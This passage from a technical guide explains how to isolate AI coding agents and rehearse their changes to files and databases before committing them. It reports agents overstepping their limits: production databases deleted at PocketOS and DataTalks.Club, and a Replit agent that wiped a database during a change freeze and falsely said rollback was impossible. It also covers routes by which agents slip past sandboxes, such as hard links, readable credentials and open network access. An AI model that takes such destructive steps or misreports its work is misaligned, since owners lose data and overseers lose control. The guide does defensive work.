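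That backup was three months old, so Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings made after it from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. But Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, attributes the recovery to the old backup but also quotes Railway saying it had restored the data.

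The less hopeful reports match Crane's first post, so they probably describe the situation before April 27. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. The claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway.

It is less clear why the agent chose that volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, from ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, is based on a later interview with Crane. It rightly warns against treating such an answer as evidence of the cause, since a model can write a convincing explanation after the event. The published accounts do not establish whether staging and production shared one volume or the agent used the wrong ID.

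### What isolation tools enforce

Three kinds of tool can put an enforced limit around an agent.

- A container, such as one run with Docker, gives programs their own view of the files, running processes and network, but uses the host computer's operating-system kernel, the core that controls access to the hardware.
- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and virtual disk.
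- An operating-system sandbox applies rules to a program that runs on the ordinary machine. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives the program a restricted view of the files, and Landlock blocks access to paths outside a permitted set.

| What to separate | Container | Virtual machine | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | hides the host's files, except folders the user mounts | has its own disk, but shared folders are live | blocks paths outside the rules, but permitted folders are live |
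| Credentials | hides those on the host unless the user passes them in | hides those on the host unless the user copies or shares them | may leave them readable, since some setups restrict only writing |
| Network | usually allows outgoing connections unless the user turns them off | usually allows outgoing connections through the host | varies; Bubblewrap can cut the network off, while Landlock controls only some connections |
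| Shared services | no protection once the agent has a connection and a valid credential | no protection once the agent has a connection and a valid credential | no protection once the agent has a connection and a valid credential |
| Resource identifiers | no check on which remote resource an ID names | no check on which remote resource an ID names | no check on which remote resource an ID names |

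The simplest way to keep test files separate from live ones is to put a full copy on a virtual machine's own disk, with no shared folders. A junction to `C:\live` would then lead nowhere, because the virtual machine has no such folder. A Linux container that mounts only the test copy stops symbolic links from reaching live files in much the same way. Hard links can still get past a container or an operating-system sandbox, because the file sits inside a permitted folder and the check ignores its other name. Hard links cannot cross disks, so a copy on a separate disk has none to the live files.

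A separate user account is a barrier that is easier to set up. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a forum discussion, one commenter recommends giving the agent its own account without administrator rights. Others reply that the account could still read any file open to all users and delete any that all users may change. A separate account can work for a folder of documents if the owner checks those permissions, but it doesn't restrict the agent's network access.

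Keeping test files next to live ones makes any mistake with a file path more damaging. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB. He had moved his Downloads and Documents folders to a second drive and asked the agent to move its working files there too, because that drive had more space.

**Credentials.** An agent can use any credential it can read for anything the credential permits, even if the person who created it intended a narrower use. PocketOS's token was for managing domains, but it could also delete databases. The test environment should therefore have its own credentials, which the live system rejects. If the agent is only told not to use the live credentials, it can still find and use them.

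A test of file changes rarely needs internet access, but the agent's model usually runs on a company's servers. The tester can keep the harness outside the sandbox and run only its tool calls inside. If the whole harness has to run inside, the tester can set the network rules to allow only the model provider's address. Even when the shell has no network access, a tool that fetches web pages from outside the sandbox can still connect the agent to the internet.

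**Shared services.** A test environment and a live system can share a database, mail account or cloud-storage account. Chandler describes how Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course site DataTalks.Club, built a new website on the infrastructure that ran his existing course platform. Claude Code mistakenly created duplicate resources, then deleted the platform's production database while trying to remove the duplicates. Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours. A separate cloud account for the new site would have kept the course database out of Claude Code's reach.

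Synchronised folders need the same care. If a test copy is in a folder that syncs to a shared drive, a container will keep the agent inside the copy, but the sync program will still delete the same files from the shared drive for everyone else.

Identifiers such as paths, server addresses, database names and volume IDs specify which resource a system should act on. The volume ID in the PocketOS request began with `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. Clear names such as `test-invoices` help, but an agent can still send the wrong one. If staging has its own account, a request that uses a live ID with a staging credential returns an error instead of deleting the resource.

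Settings files copied into a test environment often contain identifiers for live systems. For example, someone who copies an accounts program with its settings may also copy the address and password of the live database. The agent can then change live records without leaving its folder.

### Testing the isolation before a run

A tester should check these barriers before the agent starts, because a setting can look right and still have no effect. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations at AI laboratories let agents reach real systems outside the tests.

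The checks should run with the agent's account, settings and starting folder. A fixed script is better than asking the agent whether it has access, because the script tries the same things every time.

1. **List the links.** Run the commands in the table of links above and compare each target with the path of the test copy. Remove every link or mounted folder that leads outside, or replace it with a real copy. For files with hard links, copy the contents to a new disk.
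2. **Try to change a marker file.** Put a harmless text file next to the live data and record its hash. From inside the test environment, have the script try to overwrite the file and then delete it, using its full path. Afterwards, check the marker from outside. The script's own result isn't enough, because a container may let it create a file at the same path in the container's private storage while the real marker stays untouched.
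3. **List the credentials.** Search environment variables, settings files and every other file the agent can read, including files unrelated to the task. For each credential, look up what it permits. A read-only request, such as one that lists databases, can confirm whether it reaches live resources. Never test a credential by trying to delete something.
4. **Search for live identifiers.** Look through the copied files for the live system's server addresses, account numbers and database names, and replace them with test values.
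5. **Try the network.** Request a well-known website and then the live server, once by name and once by numerical address. Blocking only the lookup of names leaves numerical addresses open. Both kinds of request should fail, apart from connections the tester has deliberately allowed.

The tester should also run the script with the barriers off to check that it can detect a failure. The script should then be able to change the marker and reach the website. If it can't, it may be broken, and a clean result with the barriers on is little evidence that they work. This trial should use only the marker and a harmless website, not the live database.

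Zhong and colleagues found that shell commands and built-in file tools can have different limits, so a script that runs in the shell tests only part of the barrier. The tester can test the rest by asking the agent to edit the marker with its file editor, then checking the marker from outside again.

In the September case, the first check would have printed 614 junctions. For PocketOS, listing the links would have found nothing useful, but searching all readable files should have found the token. A read-only request using that token would then have shown the production volume. Blocking the network completely might have made the staging task impossible, because staging was also on Railway. A token limited to the staging environment would have let the work continue.

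Even if these checks pass, the agent may still have a way out of the test environment, because the script tests only the routes its author thought of. Later changes can also open new routes, so the tester should repeat the checks whenever someone rebuilds the environment or adds a folder, tool or credential.

### What tight isolation costs

Strict barriers also stop legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox was a poor fit for the job in 41 of 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked software builds, test suites or access to a graphics processor. People switched the sandbox off after repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside it.

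The limits on an agent are hard to change during a run. With Docker or Bubblewrap, the user chooses the visible folders at the start and has to create a new container or sandbox to change them. A program under Landlock can add restrictions while it runs but can't remove any. None of these tools can pause at an unexpected file access and let the user decide, so users have to predict what the agent will need or rerun failed work.

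Virtual machines also use more memory and disk space. In *Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, davidellett complained that Anthropic's desktop program started a virtual machine even when he only wanted to chat. The extra memory and disk use is hard to justify for a conversation, but reasonable for rehearsing changes to a company's contracts.

These drawbacks are easier to accept in a rehearsal than in everyday work, because a failed run on test data wastes only time. If the agent needs a missing font or reference file, the tester can add a copy to the environment and start again. The option to rerun commands outside the sandbox should stay off, since accepting it once gives the command access to live files. A filesystem that holds changes for review can reduce the need for some of these restrictions, but it cannot recall a request the agent has already sent to an outside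 service.

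## Holding back file changes until they are reviewed

A held-back change looks finished to the agent but doesn't affect the original files until the user commits it. For example, the agent can delete a folder and no longer see it when listing the parent folder, even though the original is still in place. The user then reviews a list of the changes and either commits them or aborts, which discards them.

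The idea is older than AI agents. In 2013, researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, presented Mbox, a Linux tool that could hold back any program's file changes and let the user choose which to keep.

Holding back file changes for review suits agents because the user judges changes instead of commands. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to delete all log files in the folder `/logs`. It is unclear from the request whether subfolders count, or whether a hidden file such as `.system.log` is a log file. The agent's command will settle both questions, and many users couldn't tell how from reading it, but they could tell from a list of deleted files.

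### How an overlay holds changes back

Linux includes a filesystem, OverlayFS, that can keep an agent's changes separate from the original files until they are reviewed. It combines two folders, which the Linux kernel documentation calls the lower and upper layers. The lower layer holds the originals, and OverlayFS never writes to it. The upper layer starts empty and receives every change. The agent works in a merged view of the two, where a file in the upper layer hides any original of the same name.

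- **Writes.** When the agent first opens an original for writing, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer, and the edits go into the copy. This is known as copy-on-write.
- **Deletions.** OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the original. A whiteout is a special device file or an empty file with a particular attribute, according to AlmaLinux's copy of the documentation.
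- **Renames.** OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer under its new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. Renaming a 2 GB video therefore usually means copying 2 GB, although the contents stay the same.

Suppose an agent working in a folder corrects an amount in `rent.txt`, deletes `notes.txt` and renames `scan001.pdf` to `lease.pdf`.

| Agent's operation | Stored in the upper layer | Shown to the reviewer |
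|---|---|---|
| edits `rent.txt` | a full copy of `rent.txt` with the new amount | Modified: `rent.txt`, with the old and new lines |
| deletes `notes.txt` | a whiteout named `notes.txt` | Deleted: `notes.txt` |
| renames `scan001.pdf` | a full copy named `lease.pdf` and a whiteout named `scan001.pdf` | Renamed: `scan001.pdf` to `lease.pdf` |

The upper layer records the last change, a rename, only as a new file and a whiteout, so the review tool has to compare file contents to work out that the two belong together. A tool that didn't compare them would list one added file and one deleted file, and the user might think the scan was lost.

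At this point the agent sees two files, the corrected `rent.txt` and `lease.pdf`. The original folder still has all three, unchanged. The user's decision leads to one of these results:

| Decision | Original folder afterwards |
|---|---|
| commit | the corrected `rent.txt` and `lease.pdf` |
| abort | the old `rent.txt`, `notes.txt` and `scan001.pdf` |

A Linux tool called `try` holds back the file changes made by a single command until the user has reviewed them. Its README, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, describes it as a prototype and warns against using it as a full sandbox, since the command can still use the network.

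### Changing the originals and keeping the old versions

An overlay hides the changes from every other program until the user commits them. If an agent renames a year of invoices, the accounting program still reads the old names. Committing makes the new names visible, but the user can then no longer abort. Gyawali and colleagues consider this a poor fit for agents, because users may notice a mistake only after doing a lot of other work.

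The design for NaSh, a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, includes an inverse overlay. The agent changes the original files directly, and the system saves the old versions in a separate layer. In the example, the folder would immediately contain the corrected `rent.txt` and `lease.pdf`, and the layer would hold the old `rent.txt`, `notes.txt` and `scan001.pdf`. The system commits the changes by discarding the old versions, or aborts them by putting the old versions back.

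Each command gets its own layer, so the user can reverse one command and keep later ones, or restore selected files. A long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow down file access, whereas with ordinary overlays, each command's layer would add to the stack the system has to search.

Selective undo can create conflicts. If two commands change the same file, undoing only the first would also erase the second change. Gyawali and colleagues suggest using version numbers to detect this. They have no easy solution for conflicts between different files, such as when one command installs a program and the next installs another that depends on it.

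An inverse overlay also doesn't hold changes back, so a mistaken deletion takes effect at once, and a sync program can copy it to everyone who shares the folder before the user looks at the list. An inverse overlay is therefore better suited to undoing mistakes in everyday work than to rehearsing a risky job. The paper is a design proposal and contains no measurements or tests.

### Filesystem snapshots and Git

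Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of a whole folder tree almost instantly. The snapshot shares unchanged data with the live files, so it takes little extra space at first.

Zhong and colleagues point out that such a snapshot isn't tied to the agent's session. It covers only the folders someone chose in advance, and it mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's. If the user writes two pages while the agent sorts files in the same tree, restoring the snapshot removes those pages too. The files must also already be on one of these filesystems, and moving them there takes substantial work.

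Programmers often rely on Git instead. Git can show changes line by line and restore any version someone has committed, but it has three gaps here:

- It doesn't cover files outside the project folder.
- It skips files that the project's `.gitignore` list excludes, which often include passwords and large data files.
- It keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete. In the September case described earlier, a clean-up script did so.

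A harness can make some changes recoverable by keeping a second Git repository elsewhere. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that saves the project's state after each step in a hidden repository under the user's home folder. OpenDev also has a one-command undo, but its log covers only changes made with the agent's built-in tools, so it can't undo a deletion made in the shell. The hidden repository can help recover files deleted that way, though an agent with full access to the home folder could delete the repository too.

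### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, an experimental filesystem, holds back every file change an agent makes, including changes made by shell commands. It sits between the agent and the whole ordinary filesystem, and the agent's commands can't bypass it. The agent also can't commit its own changes, because the Linux kernel rejects commit requests from the agent.

YoloFS stages changes by storing new and changed contents in a separate area. A table in memory tracks where each changed path's contents are stored, so `lease.pdf` can refer to the original `scan001.pdf` without a copy. A journal on disk records every change. YoloFS uses the journal to produce the review list and can rebuild the held-back state from it after a crash.

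If the agent has swapped the names of two files, committing the change by moving one straight to its new name would overwrite the other. YoloFS therefore moves both to temporary names first.

YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by putting a marker in its journal, and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier marker and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes until the session ends, so the user can still see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if the reversal was a mistake.

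Holding back writes doesn't stop an agent from reading a password and sending it somewhere, so YoloFS also has a permission rule for each path. The rule can allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow only reading, ask about everything, or deny everything. A folder's rule applies to its contents unless a more specific rule overrides it.

When a command tries to open a file covered by an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program. The user can answer for this access only or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The sandboxes in the previous section can't pause a command this way.

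For example, if an agent builds a program containing a malicious component that tries to read a private login key, the user sees a request to read that key, which is much easier to judge than a request to run `cargo build`.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small software projects, each with a routine command that also did damage. The cleanup command deleted the README, for example, and the code checker deleted source files. In three projects the agent could read the damaging code in a single script. In five, the code was behind one or more intermediate files, and in the other three it was inside a compiled program.

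The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and compared it with three other harnesses. They did not specifically warn the agent to look for damage.

| Setup | Agent reversed the damage | Damage held for review | Agent asked before continuing | Damage to original files | Command did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
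| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex looks safe in this table only because its sandbox blocked the command and it then asked the user whether to rerun it outside the sandbox. The prompt didn't mention the hidden damage, so a user who wanted the work finished could easily have agreed.

With YoloFS, the agent often recognised damage unrelated to the task. When a code checker deleted two files, the agent called this unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. When a packaging command deleted the source folder, the agent reversed the change and traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

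It accepted the damage in three projects:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment.
- An installer replaced two settings files with standard values. The agent thought this was expected during installation.
- A tool for fixing settings reset them. The agent read the files and took the changes for the requested fixes.

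In all three cases, the damage looked like part of the task. The agent could see what had changed but didn't know that the user needed the old files or settings. Hiding the code doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the deployment script was among the easiest to read, and the agent reversed the damage from two of the three compiled programs.

An agent that tidies files by clearing out duplicates is supposed to delete things, so a wrong deletion looks much like the correct ones. It would stand out more from a code checker, which few people expect to delete anything. The agent would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes when tidying files than the 8 out of 11.

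The test was also small, with 11 tasks and one reported outcome for each. Even if the tasks were a random sample of such problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easier to spot. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the changes from the benefit of being able to undo them.

No person reviewed the three remaining cases. The damaging changes were still pending, so Zhong and colleagues count these cases as correctable, but a user might have accepted the changes for the same reason the agent did.

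### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

A second test checked whether YoloFS interfered with normal work. Each of its 112 tasks involved a single operation, such as reading, copying, moving or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some outside, and some behind symbolic links. The test system approved every permission request, and a program checked the files afterwards.

| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | User prompts per task | Prompts per task inside the project | Tool calls per task |
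|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex had the same number of prompts as Claude Code with YoloFS and completed every task. But Codex allows writing inside the project without holding the changes back, so its user would have had fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

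The prompt count leaves out the final review. The researchers counted an interaction only when the agent couldn't continue without the user, and the review comes after the agent has finished. One review may well take less time than answering all the prompts in a job with hundreds of commands, but it could take longer for a single rename.

YoloFS added little delay. Its speed when reading and writing a large file was within about 2% of normal. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS in that test. In another test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers had become too long for the kernel. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so someone on Windows or a Mac would need a Linux virtual machine.

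### What other rollback systems cover

Restoring files can cause new problems if a program is still running. Suppose an agent loads a spreadsheet into a Python session, changes it and saves it. The user restores the old file, but the Python session still holds the changed version in memory. The next save puts the unwanted changes back.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and running processes together. It freezes the current overlay layer of files and adds a new one on top, and it keeps a paused copy of the processes that can resume from the same point. It takes the snapshot between the agent's actions, when no file is half-written, so the saved files and processes match.

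DeltaBox is designed for agents that try many solutions to a programming problem and often return to an earlier point. In tests, it took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save a state and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. Two systems based on virtual machines took about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore. In replays of 12 recorded searches, saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox and over 40% with the other two.

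That speed matters less to someone who restores a folder once a week. DeltaBox also covers fewer files than YoloFS, because it restores only the task's folder. It has no review step in which a user approves the changes.

*Planarian* (2026) also reports that frequent snapshots add little running time. Saving the agent's sandbox after every tool call added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-building tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. The researchers recorded the agent's tool calls once and replayed them on each system, so differences in the model's behaviour didn't affect the comparison.

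In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) tried a simpler method. Before running a command that may change files, the system copies the whole project folder. If the command reports an error, the system restores the copy. If the command finishes normally, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy. A filter blocks commands listed as dangerous and lets those listed as read-only run without a copy.

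Yan reports that the system added 14.5% to the running time, but the paper's own figures give 39%. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds went to copying a 250 MB folder. If copying time grows in proportion to folder size, a 100 GB folder would add about 12 minutes to every such command.

The rule for restoring files is a more serious problem. Many of the destructive commands described earlier, including the moves by Gupta's agent, finished without an error, so Yan's system would have kept their changes and deleted the copy needed to undo them. The system passed all 80 attempts across 10 scenarios, but its 20 rollback tests covered only commands that failed.

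| System | What it can restore | Reported cost | Size of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | files anywhere the agent can reach | up to about 2% on large-file access; 3.5 seconds to commit over 100,000 files | 11 tasks with hidden damage and 112 routine tasks |
| NaSh | files, by putting back old versions | none measured | none |
| DeltaBox | the task folder and running processes | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore | 12 recorded searches |
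| Planarian | the agent's sandbox | 1% and under 3% of running time | 25 tasks |
| Yan's prototype | a project folder, only after a reported error | 1.82 seconds for 250 MB | 80 attempts in 10 scenarios |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different machines and tasks. But they do suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to run an agent without a way to undo its changes. There is much less evidence that reviewers notice harmful changes.

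### What a review can miss

Aborting a session restores the files, but it doesn't undo a password leak or recall an email. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that can delay actions on outside services until the user commits. Once the system releases those actions, it can only record them or try to compensate for their effects.

The originals may also change while the agent is working. If the user corrects a phone number in `rent.txt` after the agent has copied the file, committing the agent's version would erase the correction. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a safer procedure for several agents that share a project. Before writing anything, the system checks every file in the commit against the current originals. It combines edits to different lines, but if two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it stops the whole commit and reports the line numbers.

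Combining edits can still produce a bad result, such as when one agent renames a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. *Aegis OS* can run a test on the combined files and cancel the commit if the test fails. With contracts or spreadsheets, it is simpler to keep people out of the folder until the review is over.

The biggest practical problem is that the list of file changes can be too long to read. The Linux kernel test committed more than 100,000 files, and nobody could review that many one by one. A user who approves every command because there are too many prompts may also approve every file change because the list has too many lines.

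A list of changed file names may not be enough for a reviewer. If a partial write cuts off the end of a contract, the list shows the file as modified, just as it would if the agent had corrected a date. File sizes would reveal a large loss, but the reviewer would have to compare the text to notice a missing paragraph.

The user can shorten the list of changes to review by writing down the expected changes before the run. For a job that should only rename scans, a script can check that every original still exists under some name with the same hash, then show only deletions, changed contents and new files. If the agent renames 2,000 scans and overwrites one, the user reviews one problem instead of 2,000 lines.

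This works less well when the agent has to use judgment. A script can confirm that an agent deleted only exact duplicates, but it can't determine which of two different drafts the user wanted to keep. For these jobs, the user can have the agent move unwanted files to a separate folder instead of deleting them, and review them a few dozen at a time.

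## Rehearsing changes to databases and outside services

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Other users normally can't see the changes until the program commits the transaction, and the program can discard them before then by rolling it back.

Suppose an agent merges two customer records in a transaction, moving the orders from one record to the other and then deleting the empty record. If the connection fails between the two steps, the database undoes the move. But if the records belong to a couple who share an email address, the merge is a mistake, and the database still commits it without an error. A transaction also covers only the database, so if the agent emails the customer, rolling back doesn't unsend the email.

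Once a transaction is committed, undoing it requires a backup or a saved earlier version. People also call this a rollback, which causes confusion. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from Replit, which sells app-building tools, deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got his data back.

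### Three ways to rehearse a database change

The quickest rehearsal is to run the change inside a transaction on the live database, look at the result and roll back. This uses the real data, but it has several traps:

- The transaction locks the rows it changes until it ends. If the agent spends ten minutes deciding what to do next, anyone else who wants to edit those customers has to wait.
- An agent that can send any command can send `COMMIT`.
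- Some commands commit on their own. In MySQL, changing a table's structure commits whatever transaction is open.
- PostgreSQL can postpone some of its checks until the commit, so a rehearsal that ends in a rollback may skip them.

This method therefore suits a finished script that someone has already read, while an agent still working out what to do needs a separate database.

One option is to restore a full backup onto another server. The agent can then commit freely, and the tester can run the company's software against the result. Restoring the backup also shows that it works. However, larger databases take more time and storage to restore.

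A copy-on-write branch avoids most of the time and storage that a full copy takes. Like a file overlay, it shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds branches to a database called MatrixOne. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 KB of storage, while copying it in full took 115 seconds and 34 GB.

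| | Rolled-back transaction | Full restored copy | Copy-on-write branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to start | almost none | grows with the database | small, then grows with the changes |
| Locks | real, and can block live users | nobody is waiting, so blocking goes unnoticed | nobody is waiting, so blocking goes unnoticed |
| Load from other users | real | missing unless the tester simulates it | missing, though the branch may share hardware with the live database |
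| Triggers that send messages | run, and a rollback can't recall the messages | run, and may use real addresses | run, and may use real addresses |
| Other people's changes | arrive during the test | missing after the backup was made | missing after the branch was made |

A trigger is code that the database runs when a row changes. A copy of a customer database usually includes the triggers and the customers' real email addresses, so a test merge can send real messages. Background programs that start alongside the copy can also send them. Blocking the test server's outgoing connections prevents both.

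A branch also needs its own credentials, or the agent could repeat the PocketOS accident.

### How well branches work for agents

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, including software development, data cleaning and simulation. In each test, agents repeatedly created a branch, changed it and ran queries to check the result. None of the six completed all five kinds of work within two hours.

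The two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, failed for opposite reasons. Neon starts a separate computing server for each branch. Queries then run at full speed, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Neon's hosted service also allowed only 20 active branches at once, so it finished only 33 of the 1,000 steps in a test that explored many possible plans.

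Dolt keeps all its branches in one program and creates them almost instantly. But each query has to work through a data structure that grows with the number of branches and changes, which made some reads thousands of times slower than Neon's. Dolt finished 170 of the same 1,000 steps.

These limits matter when hundreds of agents run in parallel, but rehearsing one customer merge takes only a few branches. Both systems completed the test that used ten branches in sequence.

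PostgreSQL 18 can also make a quick copy that shares storage with the original, but only on certain filesystems and only while nobody else is connected to the original database, which is hard to arrange on a live system. Ang and colleagues also ran all their tests without other users, so the results don't show how branches behave when the live data keeps changing.

For a review, comparing the branch with the original matters more than creating the branch quickly. Dolt was the only system in the benchmark with full built-in support for this comparison. MatrixOne, which was not in the benchmark, has it too. With 1,000 changed rows in the 100 GB table, MatrixOne's built-in comparison took 0.2 seconds, while an ordinary query took more than five minutes. With a million changed rows, the built-in comparison took about 3 seconds. Both tests of the built-in comparison used a table with a primary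 key, a column such as a customer number that identifies each row. Without one, the comparison with a million changed rows took a minute. The team ran the tests itself, and most of its members work for MatrixOrigin, which makes the database.

A running program can hold outdated information after a database returns to an earlier state, just as it can after files are restored. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python session that still has the database's structure from another branch in memory. For a rehearsal, the simplest remedy is to restart every connected program.

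### Write-audit-publish

Data teams use a similar method for tables that they rebuild or extend in batches, such as a nightly sales report. The method, known as write-audit-publish, has three steps:

1. **Write.** The agent writes the new data to a hidden version of the table. Reports and other programs continue to read the old version.
2. **Audit.** A script checks the hidden version, for example for missing rows or totals that don't add up.
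3. **Publish.** If the checks pass, the system makes the hidden version the one that everyone reads. If they fail, the old version stays in place.

Apache Iceberg, a format for large data tables, supports this with branches. Publishing can be very quick because the system only has to change which version the table's name refers to.

The method works best when only one process writes to the table. If a salesperson edits the live table during the audit, replacing that table with the hidden version erases the edit. A system that merges row by row can keep both sets of changes if they affect different rows. Gou and colleagues point out that Iceberg and similar systems compare whole files or tables, so two branches that change different rows of the same table can still conflict.

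### An example with duplicate customers

An agent has found two records that seem to belong to the same person:

| Customer | Name | Email | Phone | Address | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana Silva | ana@example.com | none | 4 Mill Road | 3 |
| 257 | A. Silva | ana@example.com | 555-0142 | 4 Mill Road | 2 |

At 10:00 the tester creates a branch, where the agent copies the phone number to record 101, moves the two orders to that record and deletes record 257. The comparison should show exactly four differences: one changed customer, one deleted customer and two changed orders. The total number of orders should still be five. A person then decides whether A. Silva really is Ana, because these checks can't establish that.

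Meanwhile, at 10:20, Ana updates her address in the live record 101. The agent has changed the phone number in the same record. Git4Data compares whole rows, so it treats this as a conflict even though the two edits affect different columns. It offers three policies:

| Policy | Record 101 after the merge | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| `FAIL` | new address, no phone number, because the merge stops | nothing, and record 257 is still there |
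| `SKIP` | new address, no phone number | the phone number, because the merge deletes record 257 |
| `ACCEPT` | old address, with the phone number | the new address |

`FAIL` is the only safe choice here. `SKIP` keeps the live version of only that row and still deletes the record that held the phone number.

At 10:30 Ana places another order, and the website files it under record 257. This time there is no conflict, because no row has changed on both sides. The merge keeps the new order but deletes the customer it belongs to. Changes to different rows can break a rule together even though each set is fine by itself, a problem that Gou and colleagues list as unsolved. A foreign key, which requires every order to belong to an existing customer, should catch this if the database enforces the rule during merges.

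For a small job, it is easier to use the branch only for the rehearsal. The tester turns the approved changes into a script and runs it on the live database in one transaction. The script locks both customer records, then stops if either record or its orders have changed since 10:00. It holds the locks for moments instead of the half hour that the agent and the reviewer needed.

### Queuing outside actions until the commit

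Suppose the company also emails customers when it merges their accounts. The agent can queue the email in a table, often called an outbox, in the same database. If the transaction rolls back, the queued email disappears with the other changes. If it commits, a separate program sends the email. During a rehearsal that program stays off, and the reviewer can read what it would have sent.

Queuing doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue. For example, an agent that has to record a payment's reference number can't finish until the payment has gone through. The tester can split the job at that point or supply a simulated reply.

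*Cordon* applies the same idea to a whole task. It intercepts the agent's tool calls, keeps file changes in a private copy, and queues messages and requests to other services in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each action used. If an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises the log and drafts a chat message from the summary, Cordon can trace the message back to the password. When the task ends, it checks all the changes and queued actions together, then commits them, discards them or asks the user.

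Cordon treats file changes and messages as a single unit only until the commit. It then publishes the file changes together but has to send the messages one at a time, and it can't recall a sent message if a later one fails. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. The researchers also adapted nine existing kinds of defence, such as output filters and sandboxes, and tried each on five of the workflows. These defences stopped 14 of the 45 actions, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before they took effect.

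The score of 45 out of 45 is less impressive than it sounds, because the team wrote the workflows itself and a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the agent completed 90% and 100% of tasks with Cordon, compared with 87.5% and 100% without it, so Cordon did not appear to get in the way of ordinary work. But the paper doesn't report how often Cordon interrupted those harmless tasks to ask for approval.

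An intercepted action can still go ahead if the user approves it, so a user who clicks "yes" out of habit would get little protection. When the researchers set the test system to approve every request, the 45 workflows produced 45 approvals. Approving everything also raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting risky actions lowered the average to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early.

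One of Cordon's rules flags commands that delete many files at once, so it would also flag an agent that is correctly removing 500 duplicates. The private copy holds only files and some settings, so the customer merge would still need a database branch.

In 15 trials, Cordon undid the agent's file changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task every time. Git's strongest clean-up commands succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials and failed in those where the agent had changed file permissions.

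### Reversing an effect afterwards

If an action has to happen during the job, a second action may be able to reverse it. A refund reverses a payment, and a cancellation reverses a booking. Database researchers have studied these compensating actions since the 1980s.

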